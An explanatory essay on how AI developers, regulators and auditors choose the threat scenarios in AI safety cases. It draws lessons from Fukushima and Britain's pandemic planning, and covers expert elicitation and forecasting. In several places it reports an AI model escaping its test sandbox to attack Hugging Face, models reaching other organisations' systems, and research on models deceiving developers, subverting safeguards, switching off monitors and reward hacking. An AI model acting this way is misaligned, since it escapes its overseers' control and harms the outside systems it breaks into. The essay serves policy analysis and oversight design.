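OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, serves as both its framework under California's SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. It covers the Code's four named risks and uses California's phrase "foreseeable and material". It also gives more than 50 fatalities or $1 billion of losses from a single incident as an example of severe harm. California's casualty figure also counts serious injuries, so an accident that seriously injured 200 people and killed nobody would meet it but not OpenAI's fatality figure, although OpenAI doesn't present its example as a complete definition.

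Combining the two sets of rules made the list longer. OpenAI took its definition of cyber risk from the Code. That definition includes helping other people carry out attacks, so it covers the criminal who directs an agent against a hospital. Under loss of control, OpenAI added California's wording about conduct that would be a crime if a human did it. These figures and categories also cover much smaller disasters than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which starts at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

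OpenAI then describes up to three tiers for each risk. In the first biological and chemical tier, a model is little more useful than a search engine, except perhaps to experts. In the second, it gives novices meaningfully more help creating known threats than the tools of 2021 did. In the third, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes every step of making a biological weapon without human help. The heading comes from the law, but the second tier is close to the threshold OpenAI already called High.

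A legal text can add a threat to a company's list without changing much else, as happened with nuclear weapons. OpenAI had stopped tracking them under its Preparedness Framework. They are back on its list because both legal texts name them, but none of the three tiers mentions them. OpenAI repeats its point about classified information and says it mainly builds safeguards against biological and chemical threats.

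OpenAI hasn't published tiers for harmful manipulation either. It calls its approach "exploratory" and thinks that monitoring for influence operations after release works better than testing a model beforehand. That is reasonable, since a propaganda campaign depends on accounts, audiences and timing that don't exist in a laboratory. But the approach is hard to reconcile with the Code, which requires tiers for all four named risks. The full framework that OpenAI gives the AI Office may contain more than the public summary.

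OpenAI says it estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three risks, but it publishes no probabilities. Staff use a "holistic judgment" of the evidence to decide whether a model has reached a tier. The company may consult outside experts but doesn't promise to. Several executives can propose changes to the framework, and OpenAI's legal department oversees the process and decides which updates are necessary. Two boards see any important change, and OpenAI must publish the change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

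### Suing over a scenario

The attack on Hugging Face in July was a borderline case under these definitions. A model that breaks out of a test environment is evading its developer's control, which is a kind of danger the laws list, but nothing reported about the incident suggests damage close to $1 billion.

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. He accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). Both claims rest on general laws that don't depend on a list of AI threat scenarios. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta's office calls the Hugging Face hack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous.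 OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

A court can therefore consider a scenario that was on no list or fell below every threshold. It usually does so after the harm, when almost anything looks foreseeable. In this case the claim has some support from before the event, because OpenAI warned in its 2025 framework that a capable model might get round its sandbox. But a company that writes down a danger and fails to prevent it has given its opponents evidence, so its lawyers may prefer a shorter list. Courts can reduce this incentive by asking what a competent developer should have known, whether or not the company wrote it down.

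OpenAI has proposed a more specific rule. Lehane wants to require companies to give prompt written notice when a model gets past another organisation's security without permission and gains material access to its systems or data. The rule would set no minimum number of deaths, so companies would have to report small incidents that might warn of larger ones.

### Permission without published requirements

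For a time in 2026, the federal government seemed to be controlling model releases without any published list. In June, President Trump signed an executive order setting up what it called voluntary testing of frontier models. Dean Ball, a former White House staffer, argued later that month in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that it amounted to an involuntary licensing system. (Ball says these are not OpenAI's views.) The administration had revoked public access to Fable, Anthropic's latest model, over security fears, and OpenAI appeared to be giving GPT 5.6 to only a small set of American companies at the government's request.

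Ball's main complaint was that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get permission. He expected officials to refuse every general release until they had a safety standard, and he thought a good one was unlikely soon. The government body best placed to write a standard, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was reportedly under a stop-work order, and senior officials had fired its new director within days. GAO had criticised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for deciding without stated criteria, but the commission at least gave plants a description of the attack they had to stop.

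He agreed that the dangers were serious but argued that the uncertainty hurts companies. A company earns back much of the price of training a model in the few months after release, so each week of delay is expensive. Companies also learn how to improve safeguards by watching real customers use them. Keeping the standard secret might still help by preventing attackers from reading it, though he doesn't discuss this. But as in nuclear security, the company has to be able to read the standard to prepare a case that meets it.

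Ball expected something like this arrangement to last for at least the next few months. By the end of September, the administration had turned to a voluntary agreement with the companies, which left them to write the standard he thought was missing.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force and no federal agency supervises it, as the National Law Review explains.

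The accord commits each company to four layers of control. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. An internal team checks that this monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator also checks it. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the problems are fixed.

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the accord's passage on threats, under which companies should monitor "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats" and ensure that models don't hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. The part about hacking and unintended access closely matches the incidents that AI companies had disclosed over the summer, so the accord now names, among only a few dangers, one that several of the companies' own frameworks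 had handled poorly. The word "like" leaves the list open, and the passage doesn't mention nuclear weapons or manipulation.

The signatories didn't agree on how likely these threats may be or who counts as an independent auditor. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, there is no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method, and the companies are to meet regularly to develop standards themselves. They don't have to publish the audits.

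Administration officials met the signatories on 3 December to set deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. If they meet both deadlines, an auditor could start work a month before there are minimum standards to audit against. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* adds that the companies will coordinate through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. The forum's members know the technology well, but they share an interest in standards that are easy to meet.

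### What does an auditor check?

Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended", but the company decides what they are intended to do.

An auditor could test the imaginary coding agent's filters, monitoring and locks, find that they all worked as intended, and sign an accurate report, even though the safety case left out the hospital scenario.

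Auditing the list of threats is slower and less certain than testing a filter. The auditor would have to read incident logs, ask staff what worries them, look for behaviour that the company's tests don't measure, and compare the list with those of other companies. They would also need permission to report a danger that no one hired them to examine. Nobody can certify that a list is complete, but an auditor can report how they searched and what they found, which is more informative than a company's own statement that it has considered all the important threats.

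Checking controls against the company's list of threat scenarios is still worth doing. OpenAI believed its sandboxes would contain its agents, and a good auditor might have found that they wouldn't. But an auditor doing this mostly assesses how well the controls handle the listed scenarios, and the developer still chooses which scenarios to list.

### Licensed verification organisations

One proposal would put a government standard above the auditor. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark of Anthropic described an early version in 2023. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI governance nonprofit Fathom, has since promoted a similar one. In outline:

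1. The government sets safety goals, stated as outcomes.
2. It licenses private verification organisations to check whether developers meet those goals.
3. A developer that opts in must get a certificate from one of these organisations, and in return gets partial protection from lawsuits.
4. If a verification organisation fails to secure the outcomes, the government can take away its licence.

Freedman hopes to "insulate the facts" from the "coercive choices" of politics. Elected officials would decide how much harm is tolerable, and specialists would test whether a model stays within that limit. The specialists could update their tests every month without waiting for new legislation, and compete to invent better ones. California's legislature has passed SB 813, which shares some of these ideas and would set up a process for designating qualified independent organisations to assess AI risks.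 Lehane announced OpenAI's support for the bill in September.

This division of labour resembles the Red Book's and has the same weakness. Suppose the government's goal is that no model should have more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of killing 50 people. That goal doesn't specify how much evidence is needed to put the hospital scenario on the list, or whether hospitals or the developer should prevent it. If the verification organisation answers those questions alone, it is making a political choice and presenting it as a technical one.

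The government could reduce this problem by naming some compulsory scenarios and stating how much evidence is needed to add another. It would then need some technical expertise of its own, and the separation would be less clear-cut than Freedman suggests.

The policy researcher Keller Scholl rejects the scheme for a different reason. Scholl's *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* compares verification organisations with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks combined loans into packages and paid an agency to rate each package. If one agency wouldn't give the top rating, AAA, the bank could go to a more lenient competitor. The government had certified the agencies, but the penalties for bad ratings came years later and never threatened their survival, while a strict agency would lose customers immediately.

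A small calculation shows how this would affect threat scenarios. Suppose there are three verification organisations, and each has a 60% chance of noticing that the hospital scenario is missing. (The numbers are invented, and the three are independent of each other.) If the government assigns one at random, the chance that the omission stops the certificate is 60%. If the developer can keep asking until one of them approves, all three must notice, and the chance is only

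0.6³ ≈ 22%.

If all three review the case and any one of them can add a scenario, the chance is

1 − 0.4³ ≈ 94%.

The same experts therefore catch the omission about 20% of the time or more than 90% of the time, depending on who picks them and whose objection counts. Adding competitors makes it more dangerous to let the developer choose the verifier. With five competitors, the chance of stopping the certificate falls to about 8%.

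The example exaggerates the benefit of three reviews, because experts who read the same papers tend to miss the same dangers. The rating agencies' models, for instance, all gave little weight to a sharp nationwide fall in house prices. The agencies might still have missed that danger even if they had been honest and nobody could have played them off against each other.

Scholl notes that people discussed random assignment as a remedy for the rating agencies, but objects that it would remove the competition meant to make verification organisations improve. It may not remove all competition, since the government could still drop the weakest organisations from the pool and send more work to those that find real omissions. His other objection is harder to answer. Someone who buys a building wants it to meet a strict fire code because they would lose the building in a fire, but some buyers of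 AI may prefer the least strict certificate because much of the harm would fall on other people.

The list of scenarios matters more when a certificate protects a developer from lawsuits. If that protection covers a scenario that nobody examined, the public bears the losses when it causes harm. A law could limit the protection to harm from scenarios that the verifier reviewed, which would give developers a reason to list more of them.

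Scholl also thinks it unrealistic to expect facts to stay out of politics, and cites vaccines, which are safe but still politically disputed. The warning is fair, but it applies to any way of testing AI, including government testing.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access much like an employee's, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Neither commitment depends on new laws. These "embedded evaluators" could watch a model during training and ask the people who built it what had gone wrong, while most outside testers had seen only a nearly finished model.

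The two companies have since made different arrangements. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started giving this kind of access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and about the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture.

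OpenAI announced its first agreements a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It is working with four organisations, each on its own question.

| Evaluator | Company | What it examines | Freedom to choose the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Wide |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chemical and biological chapter of one Risk Report | Narrow |
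| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models work against their own safeguards | Narrow |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Wide within that run |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Moderate |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions the team will examine: whether training encourages a model to subvert its safeguards, whether tests can provoke it to do so, whether it has done so when used inside the company, and whether anyone would notice the reasoning behind it. These are good questions, but they all concern one threat scenario. Infobae's *OpenAI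 incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that OpenAI also gives Apollo access only to agreed models, for agreed periods and questions.

METR has more freedom in its first assessment at OpenAI. Within one training run, it can set its own priorities and look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than the survey METR proposed. METR had also wanted to analyse incidents inside the company, which would have been a better way to find scenarios missing from the official list.

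Transluce's assignment comes closest to auditing a list of threat scenarios. The research organisation says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it will spend six weeks reviewing the scope and quality of OpenAI's alignment evaluations, including how well they capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well on a task without doing what its designers wanted). Someone reviewing scope can point out that an important behaviour has no test. But Transluce will look only at alignment evaluations carried out after training, so it isn't checking whether OpenAI should have listed another kind of weapon.

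Critics think OpenAI has broken its promise. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* praises the choice of organisations but notes that the evaluators stay only briefly, can't read the company's internal messages, and can speak to only some of the staff. None of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired said the arrangement makes it easy to hide problems. They have a grievance against the company, but they also worked closely on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, so they know what outside investigators needed. OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase and plans a longer assessment with Transluce in early 2027, which would include how test results affect decisions to release models.

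Independence is also a problem at Anthropic. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the companies they evaluate or depend on them financially. But its first embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consulting firm that has run a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the evaluation work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. A firm that sells a company's products could lose business by reporting that the company's safety case omits a dangerous scenario.

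### Who controls what evaluators publish?

An evaluator who finds a missing scenario can put pressure on a company by publishing it. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence". The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies were asking for strict control over publication as late as 5 October. The companies worried that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to a rival.

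Anthropic told Reuters that this wasn't an accurate account of all its discussions. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports and would remove only confidential information. But the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. For example, details of how a company rewards its models during training could help a competitor and could also explain why a model learned to cheat.

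Anthropic's terms became more generous within days. The company can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require narrow redactions, but METR can publicly question them without revealing the redacted material. Anthropic is developing three levels of access, and evaluators at the lowest level, such as SecureBio, still need its approval to publish. Anthropic says it would consider giving SecureBio more freedom after the current review.

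OpenAI's terms are stricter. It can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't request a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. If an engineer told Apollo that a model had tried to switch off its monitor, Apollo couldn't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal, so readers would know that the assessment had a gap but not what was missing. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although the models that attacked other systems in July included one that the public couldn't use.

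An opinion article in Financial Express proposes that an independent security expert decide which details are too dangerous to publish, and that every report record the reasons for redactions and any serious disagreement. This would help with disputes about dangerous information. But the expert would have more trouble judging whether a training method is commercially valuable, which the company knows best.

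By early December, the evaluators at the two companies were still working under separately negotiated terms, and the accord's signatories were only beginning to discuss common audit standards. METR has the strongest position of these evaluators. If it concludes that Anthropic's list lacks an important scenario, it can tell the public, but Anthropic will decide whether to add the scenario.

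## How far should expert judgement decide?

METR's evaluators can report that a scenario is missing from Anthropic's list only if one of them thinks of it, and that usually takes specialist knowledge. Murray, Quarks and colleagues modelled nine kinds of AI-assisted cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). They began with published categories such as phishing and malware, but phishing is only one step in an attack, and the categories didn't cover what an intruder does next. Cybersecurity experts helped them describe whole attacks, including one that starts in an office network and crosses into the systems that control a power or water plant.

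Experts can also make estimates when there are no useful statistics. A large earthquake on a particular fault may happen once in several thousand years, but instruments have recorded earthquakes for little more than a century. The NRC therefore considers a good deal of expert judgement "unavoidable" in earthquake studies.

Experts who are good at identifying threat scenarios may be less good at deciding which ones to leave out. One person can justify adding a scenario by describing a route to harm that might work, but excluding it requires confidence that every route to that harm is unlikely, including routes nobody has described.

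### Weighting experts by their answers

In an ordinary meeting, the most senior or most confident expert can have too much influence. Structured elicitation reduces this problem by fixing in advance how analysts collect and combine opinions. The best-known method for testing the experts as well is Roger Cooke's Classical Model, which he set out in 1991. It has five steps:

1. Analysts write the questions they want answered, plus "seed" questions whose answers they know and the experts don't.
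2. For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high figure. The expert should think there is a 5% chance that the truth is below the low figure, a 50% chance that it is below the middle one, and a 5% chance that it is above the high one.
3. The analysts count how many true answers fall into each of the four intervals that these figures create. Over many questions, the shares should be about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. The calibration score measures how well an expert's results fit that pattern.
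4. An information score rewards narrow ranges, since an expert who says "between zero and a billion" is rarely wrong and never useful.
5. The analysts multiply the two scores to get each expert's weight, then average the experts' answers using those weights.

To get the calibration score, they calculate

2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ ÷ pᵢ),

where N is the number of seed questions, sᵢ is the share of true answers in interval i and pᵢ is the share that should be there. They then look up how often a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance, using a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. Here are two invented experts who answer ten seed questions:

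| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| True answers in the four intervals | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 3, 2, 3, 2 |
| Result of the formula | 1.5 | 10.6 |
| Calibration score | 0.68 | 0.014 |
| Information score | 1 | 2 |
| Product | 0.68 | 0.028 |
| Share of the weight | 96% | 4% |

B gives narrower ranges, but half of the true answers fall outside them, when only about one in ten should. If A then expects 2 serious break-ins a year and B expects 10, the combined estimate is 0.96 × 2 + 0.04 × 10 ≈ 2.3. Equal weights would give 6.

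*Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019) used past changes in food prices as seed questions for estimating future ones, so the seed questions closely matched the real ones. Cooke and a colleague found that teachers at a technical college scored better than their students on technical questions, so the scores seem to reflect expertise. The evidence that Cooke's weights beat a simple average is less convincing. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that one comparison judged the results by Cooke's own formula, on the same seed questions used to set the weights.

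The choice of seed questions can also distort the weights. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites advice that analysts probably need more than ten seed questions, but each extra question takes more of the experts' time. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) shows that a perfectly calibrated expert can score very badly if one unusual event affects many of the answers. For instance, if all the food prices came from a year with a fuel crisis, an expert who didn't account for the crisis would get most of them wrong.

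For a safety case, a bigger worry is that B may be the only expert who has noticed a real danger. B could be overconfident about ten other questions and still be right about this one, but the method would give B's judgement almost no weight.

### Keeping the minority view

American earthquake studies deal with outliers differently. In the mid-1990s the NRC, the Department of Energy and an industry research institute sponsored a committee to recommend how such studies should use experts. Its procedure, known by the committee's initials, SSHAC, aims to represent the whole range of technically defensible views, whether or not the experts agree. *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (Ake, Munson and colleagues, 2018) gives the current guidance.

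In the more demanding versions, a team of evaluators holds three workshops. At the first, they work out which questions matter most and what data exist. At the second, outside scientists argue for their own models and the team questions them. The team then builds a preliminary model, and at the third workshop it sees which assumptions affect the result most. The evaluators must weigh every defensible model rather than promote their own, and a separate panel checks that they haven't ignored one.

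Suppose the team gives 50% weight to a model in which destructive shaking has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year, 30% to one that puts the chance at 1 in 10,000, and 20% to one that puts it at 1 in 1,000. The average is

0.5 × 0.00001 + 0.3 × 0.0001 + 0.2 × 0.001 = 0.000235, or about 1 in 4,300.

The least popular model contributes about 85% of that. If the team had voted and adopted the winning model, its estimate would have been 1 in 100,000.

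The team still decides the weights and which views are "technically defensible", so an idea that the profession doesn't take seriously may get no weight. The procedure can also take years, which is a long time for an AI company that releases several models a year.

### The tsunami at Fukushima

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) originally designed the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant for a tsunami of 3.1 metres. In 2002 it raised the figure to 5.7 metres using a method from a committee of the Japan Society of Civil Engineers, and it later raised it again to 6.1 metres. The four reactors that the 2011 tsunami damaged stood on ground 10 metres above sea level.

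Also in 2002, a government panel of earthquake scientists warned that a tsunami-generating earthquake of about magnitude 8.2 could happen anywhere along the ocean trench off Japan's north-east coast. They put the chance at about 20% over 30 years for the whole trench and about 6% for any one stretch of it. The engineers' method relied mainly on earthquakes in the historical record, which contained no such earthquake off Fukushima.

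In 2008, TEPCO's staff calculated from the scientists' warning that a tsunami at the plant could reach 15.7 metres. A seawall would have cost tens of billions of yen and taken about four years to build. That July, an executive decided to ask the engineers' society to study the matter further before the company built anything. TEPCO gave the regulator the 15.7-metre figure on 7 March 2011. Four days later, an earthquake struck that the government's Investigation Committee recorded as magnitude 9.0. The water rose to about 15 metres around the reactors and knocked out most of the emergency power, and three reactors melted down.

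The engineers' committee that chose the method included university researchers, but about half its members came from power companies, which would have to pay for higher walls, or from organisations tied to them. The regulator was no more independent. Japan's parliament set up a commission, NAIIC, whose ten members included a seismologist, two lawyers and a local resident. After 900 hours of hearings, it found that the relationship between the regulator and TEPCO amounted to "regulatory capture", according to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*.

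TEPCO had reason to take the warning seriously even if it doubted the scientists. Their estimate of a 6% chance over 30 years is about 1 in 500 a year. If the company had given them only a one in ten chance of being right, and assumed no risk at all if they were wrong, the annual chance of such an earthquake off Fukushima would still have been about 1 in 5,000. British planners, by comparison, generally list a risk with a 1 in 100,000 chance.

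### Was the warning credible enough?

Japanese judges have disagreed about this, partly because they considered different precautions. In 2019 the Tokyo District Court acquitted three former TEPCO executives of criminal negligence. It reasoned that only shutting down the plant would have prevented the accident in the time available, and that the 2002 warning wasn't reliable enough to require a shutdown. A higher court agreed in 2023, and the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals of the two surviving executives in March 2025.

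Shareholders brought a separate civil case, and in July 2022 other judges of the same district court ordered four former executives to pay the company about 13 trillion yen. These judges found the warning credible enough to require action. They considered the cheaper precaution of making the buildings and the rooms containing vital equipment watertight. The Tokyo High Court reversed the order in June 2025, holding that the warning hadn't given the executives enough reason to foresee the disaster.

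Criminal courts demand stronger proof than civil ones, which explains some of the difference between the two district court rulings. But the rulings also fit Rudner's argument about how much evidence is enough. The judges who thought the necessary precaution was a shutdown wanted a more reliable warning than those who thought it was watertight doors.

In a third set of cases, residents sued the government for failing to make TEPCO act. The Supreme Court ruled against them in June 2022, with one judge dissenting. It said that a seawall based on the 2008 estimate probably wouldn't have stopped the actual tsunami, which came from a much larger earthquake. The court may be right about the wall, but that doesn't settle whether the warning was credible.

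### Britain's influenza plan

British experts had the wrong pandemic on their list of threats. *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, found that the country had prepared for influenza. According to City AM's *Covid-19 Inquiry*, the report also found the influenza plan inadequate for a global pandemic of the kind that struck.

The government's 2017 National Risk Register included a new infectious disease. The planners assumed it would cause several thousand cases and up to 100 deaths, whereas an influenza pandemic might infect half the population and kill as many as 750,000 people. Covid-19 has killed more than 200,000 people in Britain. The planners had therefore considered a disease like Covid-19, and deaths on that scale, but not a new disease that could kill that many people.

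This affected what they prepared. The government's 2011 strategy assumed that nobody could stop a new influenza virus from spreading, so it concentrated on treating the sick with stockpiled antiviral drugs. Those drugs don't work against a coronavirus, and the country had no system for testing and tracing millions of people. Health officials had rehearsed an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, in 2016. But government lost its memory of such exercises because staff and ministers changed frequently, according to Civil Service World's *Groupthink and churn fuelled UK government's poor pandemic response*.

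According to NHS Providers (2024), which represents health service organisations, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that ministers didn't hear a broad enough range of scientific views and often failed to challenge the ones they did hear. It also found that advisers lacked the freedom to express differing opinions and that their advice suffered from groupthink. The inquiry also examined the use of red teams, here meaning outsiders who challenge the advisers' assumptions.

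### Why the experts got it wrong

Ignorance explains only part of both failures. Hardly anyone expected a magnitude 9 earthquake off Fukushima, and nobody could have described Covid-19 in advance. More research might have helped. But TEPCO's staff had calculated almost exactly how high the tsunami would rise, and British officials had practised responding to a coronavirus outbreak.

Both countries also listened to too narrow a group. The scientists who issued the 2002 warning knew things about the trench that weren't in the engineers' historical records, and a committee that gave their view even 20% weight would probably have recommended a higher design wave. In Britain, a wider range of advisers might have asked why a new disease would stop after a few thousand cases.

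Dependence on industry was a problem in Japan, but it doesn't explain why Britain planned for influenza instead of a coronavirus, since no company stood to gain from that. A country could therefore remove every industry employee from its committees and still have members who think alike.

The fourth cause is the hardest to see from outside. TEPCO's request for more study sounded like a scientific decision, but it also postponed an expensive wall. If the company had said that a 15.7-metre wave was possible but too costly to guard against, the regulator would have had to answer. Putting more seismologists on the committee wouldn't have made the wall cheaper, but it might have made it harder to present a decision about money as doubt about the science. In Britain, a testing system that stands idle for years also costs money, but there is less evidence that anyone made a hidden decision about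 that cost.

### How accurate are AI experts?

Companies could also use AI experts' forecasts to justify leaving a scenario out, for example a forecast that no model will have some ability for years. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting, collected predictions from 169 experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records. By 2025, 38 questions had answers. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts had given it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. On four measures of AI progress, experts had given the actual results an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%.

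The institute's later panel made the same kind of mistake over a much shorter period. Late in 2025, the median expert expected the best AI model to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 on a test of very hard programming problems. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is probably "substantially underestimating" AI progress. But the test had only about 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 needed to solve just five to get that score, which could be luck.

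*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) describes a spring 2026 survey in which a panel forecast the longest software task AI could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

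People who expected rapid progress did better, though not on everything. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines forecasts by 421 people, half of whom expected AI to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Their forecasts were almost exactly right for two difficult tests and slightly too high for a third. But on a test of hacking skills, they expected 62% and the best model scored 82%. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk level to High, which it did, at first as a precaution.

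A company can't correct for experts' errors by assuming that everything will happen sooner than they say. In the laboratory trial with novices, far fewer people succeeded with AI than the researchers had planned for. Experts have often underestimated AI's test scores, but they can also overestimate how much a high-scoring AI will help someone do laboratory work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a good way to check experts' predictions. Before anyone knew the trial's results, 77 forecasters and experts predicted them and said how each possible result would change their estimates of biological risk.

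Cooke's method could be used to pick the experts with the best short-term record and trust them about catastrophes, but so far short-term AI questions make poor seed questions for estimating the chance of disaster. In the 2022 study, people's accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk.

Taking the median of many forecasts made the short-term answers considerably more accurate. That is a reason to use medians for planning, but not for excluding scenarios. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts accounts for about half of the variation in their forecasts, which a median does not show. On the programming test, a quarter of the superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% by 2030. A company that left out a scenario because the median forecast was 33% would ignore those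 forecasters.

### Asking experts for the risk itself

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. The 272 experts estimated how likely each of 24 kinds of AI risk was to cause a catastrophe by 2030. They put 18 of the risks above 10% if nothing changed. With cost-effective precautions, they still put five above 10% and all 24 above 5%.

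An expert could give a high probability of catastrophe while expecting few deaths, because a catastrophe could mean either a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Murray and colleagues cite estimates that cybercrime already costs hundreds of billions of dollars. The categories also overlap, so MIT FutureTech's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns against adding up the figures.

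The experts' priorities are more useful for deciding scope. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) reports that 26.8% of the experts named weapons and cyberattacks as a top-three concern, making it the most common choice. A company that picked one of these experts at random and covered only that person's top three concerns would have had a 73% chance of leaving out weapons and cyberattacks.

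Estimates of the most extreme outcomes vary even more. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes an Anthropic researcher who puts the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10%. He contrasts this with a project whose AI forecasters put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. The project also forecasts much smaller losses, and comparing those forecasts with what happens should eventually show whether its methods work.

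Critics think governments should ignore experts' probability estimates for AI existential risk. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that these estimates don't come from any validated method, and that a government can't justify burdensome restrictions to the public with what may be a guess. This is a strong objection to a policy that depends on whether the figure is 2% or 10%, but a weaker reason to leave a scenario out of a safety case, because the people who want to exclude it don't have a validated number either.

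A narrower question can produce a more useful answer. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* asked 46 experts to estimate the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic killing at least 100,000 people. The median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI acquired certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most of the experts didn't expect AI to match the virologists before 2030, but follow-up testing suggested that a model had already done so. The conditional estimate was still useful, because officials could tell from it which test result should lead them to reassess the risk.

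The wording of a question also matters. According to a discussion of *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted that 23% of its own members would later say that very rapid AI progress had happened by 2030. The institute's report made this look like a 23% chance of such progress, and the institute corrected it after readers complained.

### Who chose the nine cyberattacks?

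Murray and colleagues' study shows how researchers can drop scenarios before an expert panel makes any estimates. To keep the set manageable, they favoured attacks that had been common in the past and removed any that seemed unrealistic, such as an amateur attacking critical infrastructure. Amateurs generally can't do that without AI, but whether AI would change this is one of the things a safety case needs to establish. The study did include pairs of scenarios to test whether AI helps attackers reach bigger targets, but not for amateurs. It also covered only people misusing AI, not an AI agent breaking into a company on its own.

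Nine of the 43 experts approached for the estimates agreed to take part. They discussed one scenario, a ransomware attack in which criminals lock up a small company's data and demand money. They disagreed much more about the number of attackers and the amount of damage than about probabilities. Some of those whose estimates were far from the group's average gave suitably wide ranges, but others didn't. One expert's estimate for attackers with AI was a third of the starting figure for attackers without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked that figure.

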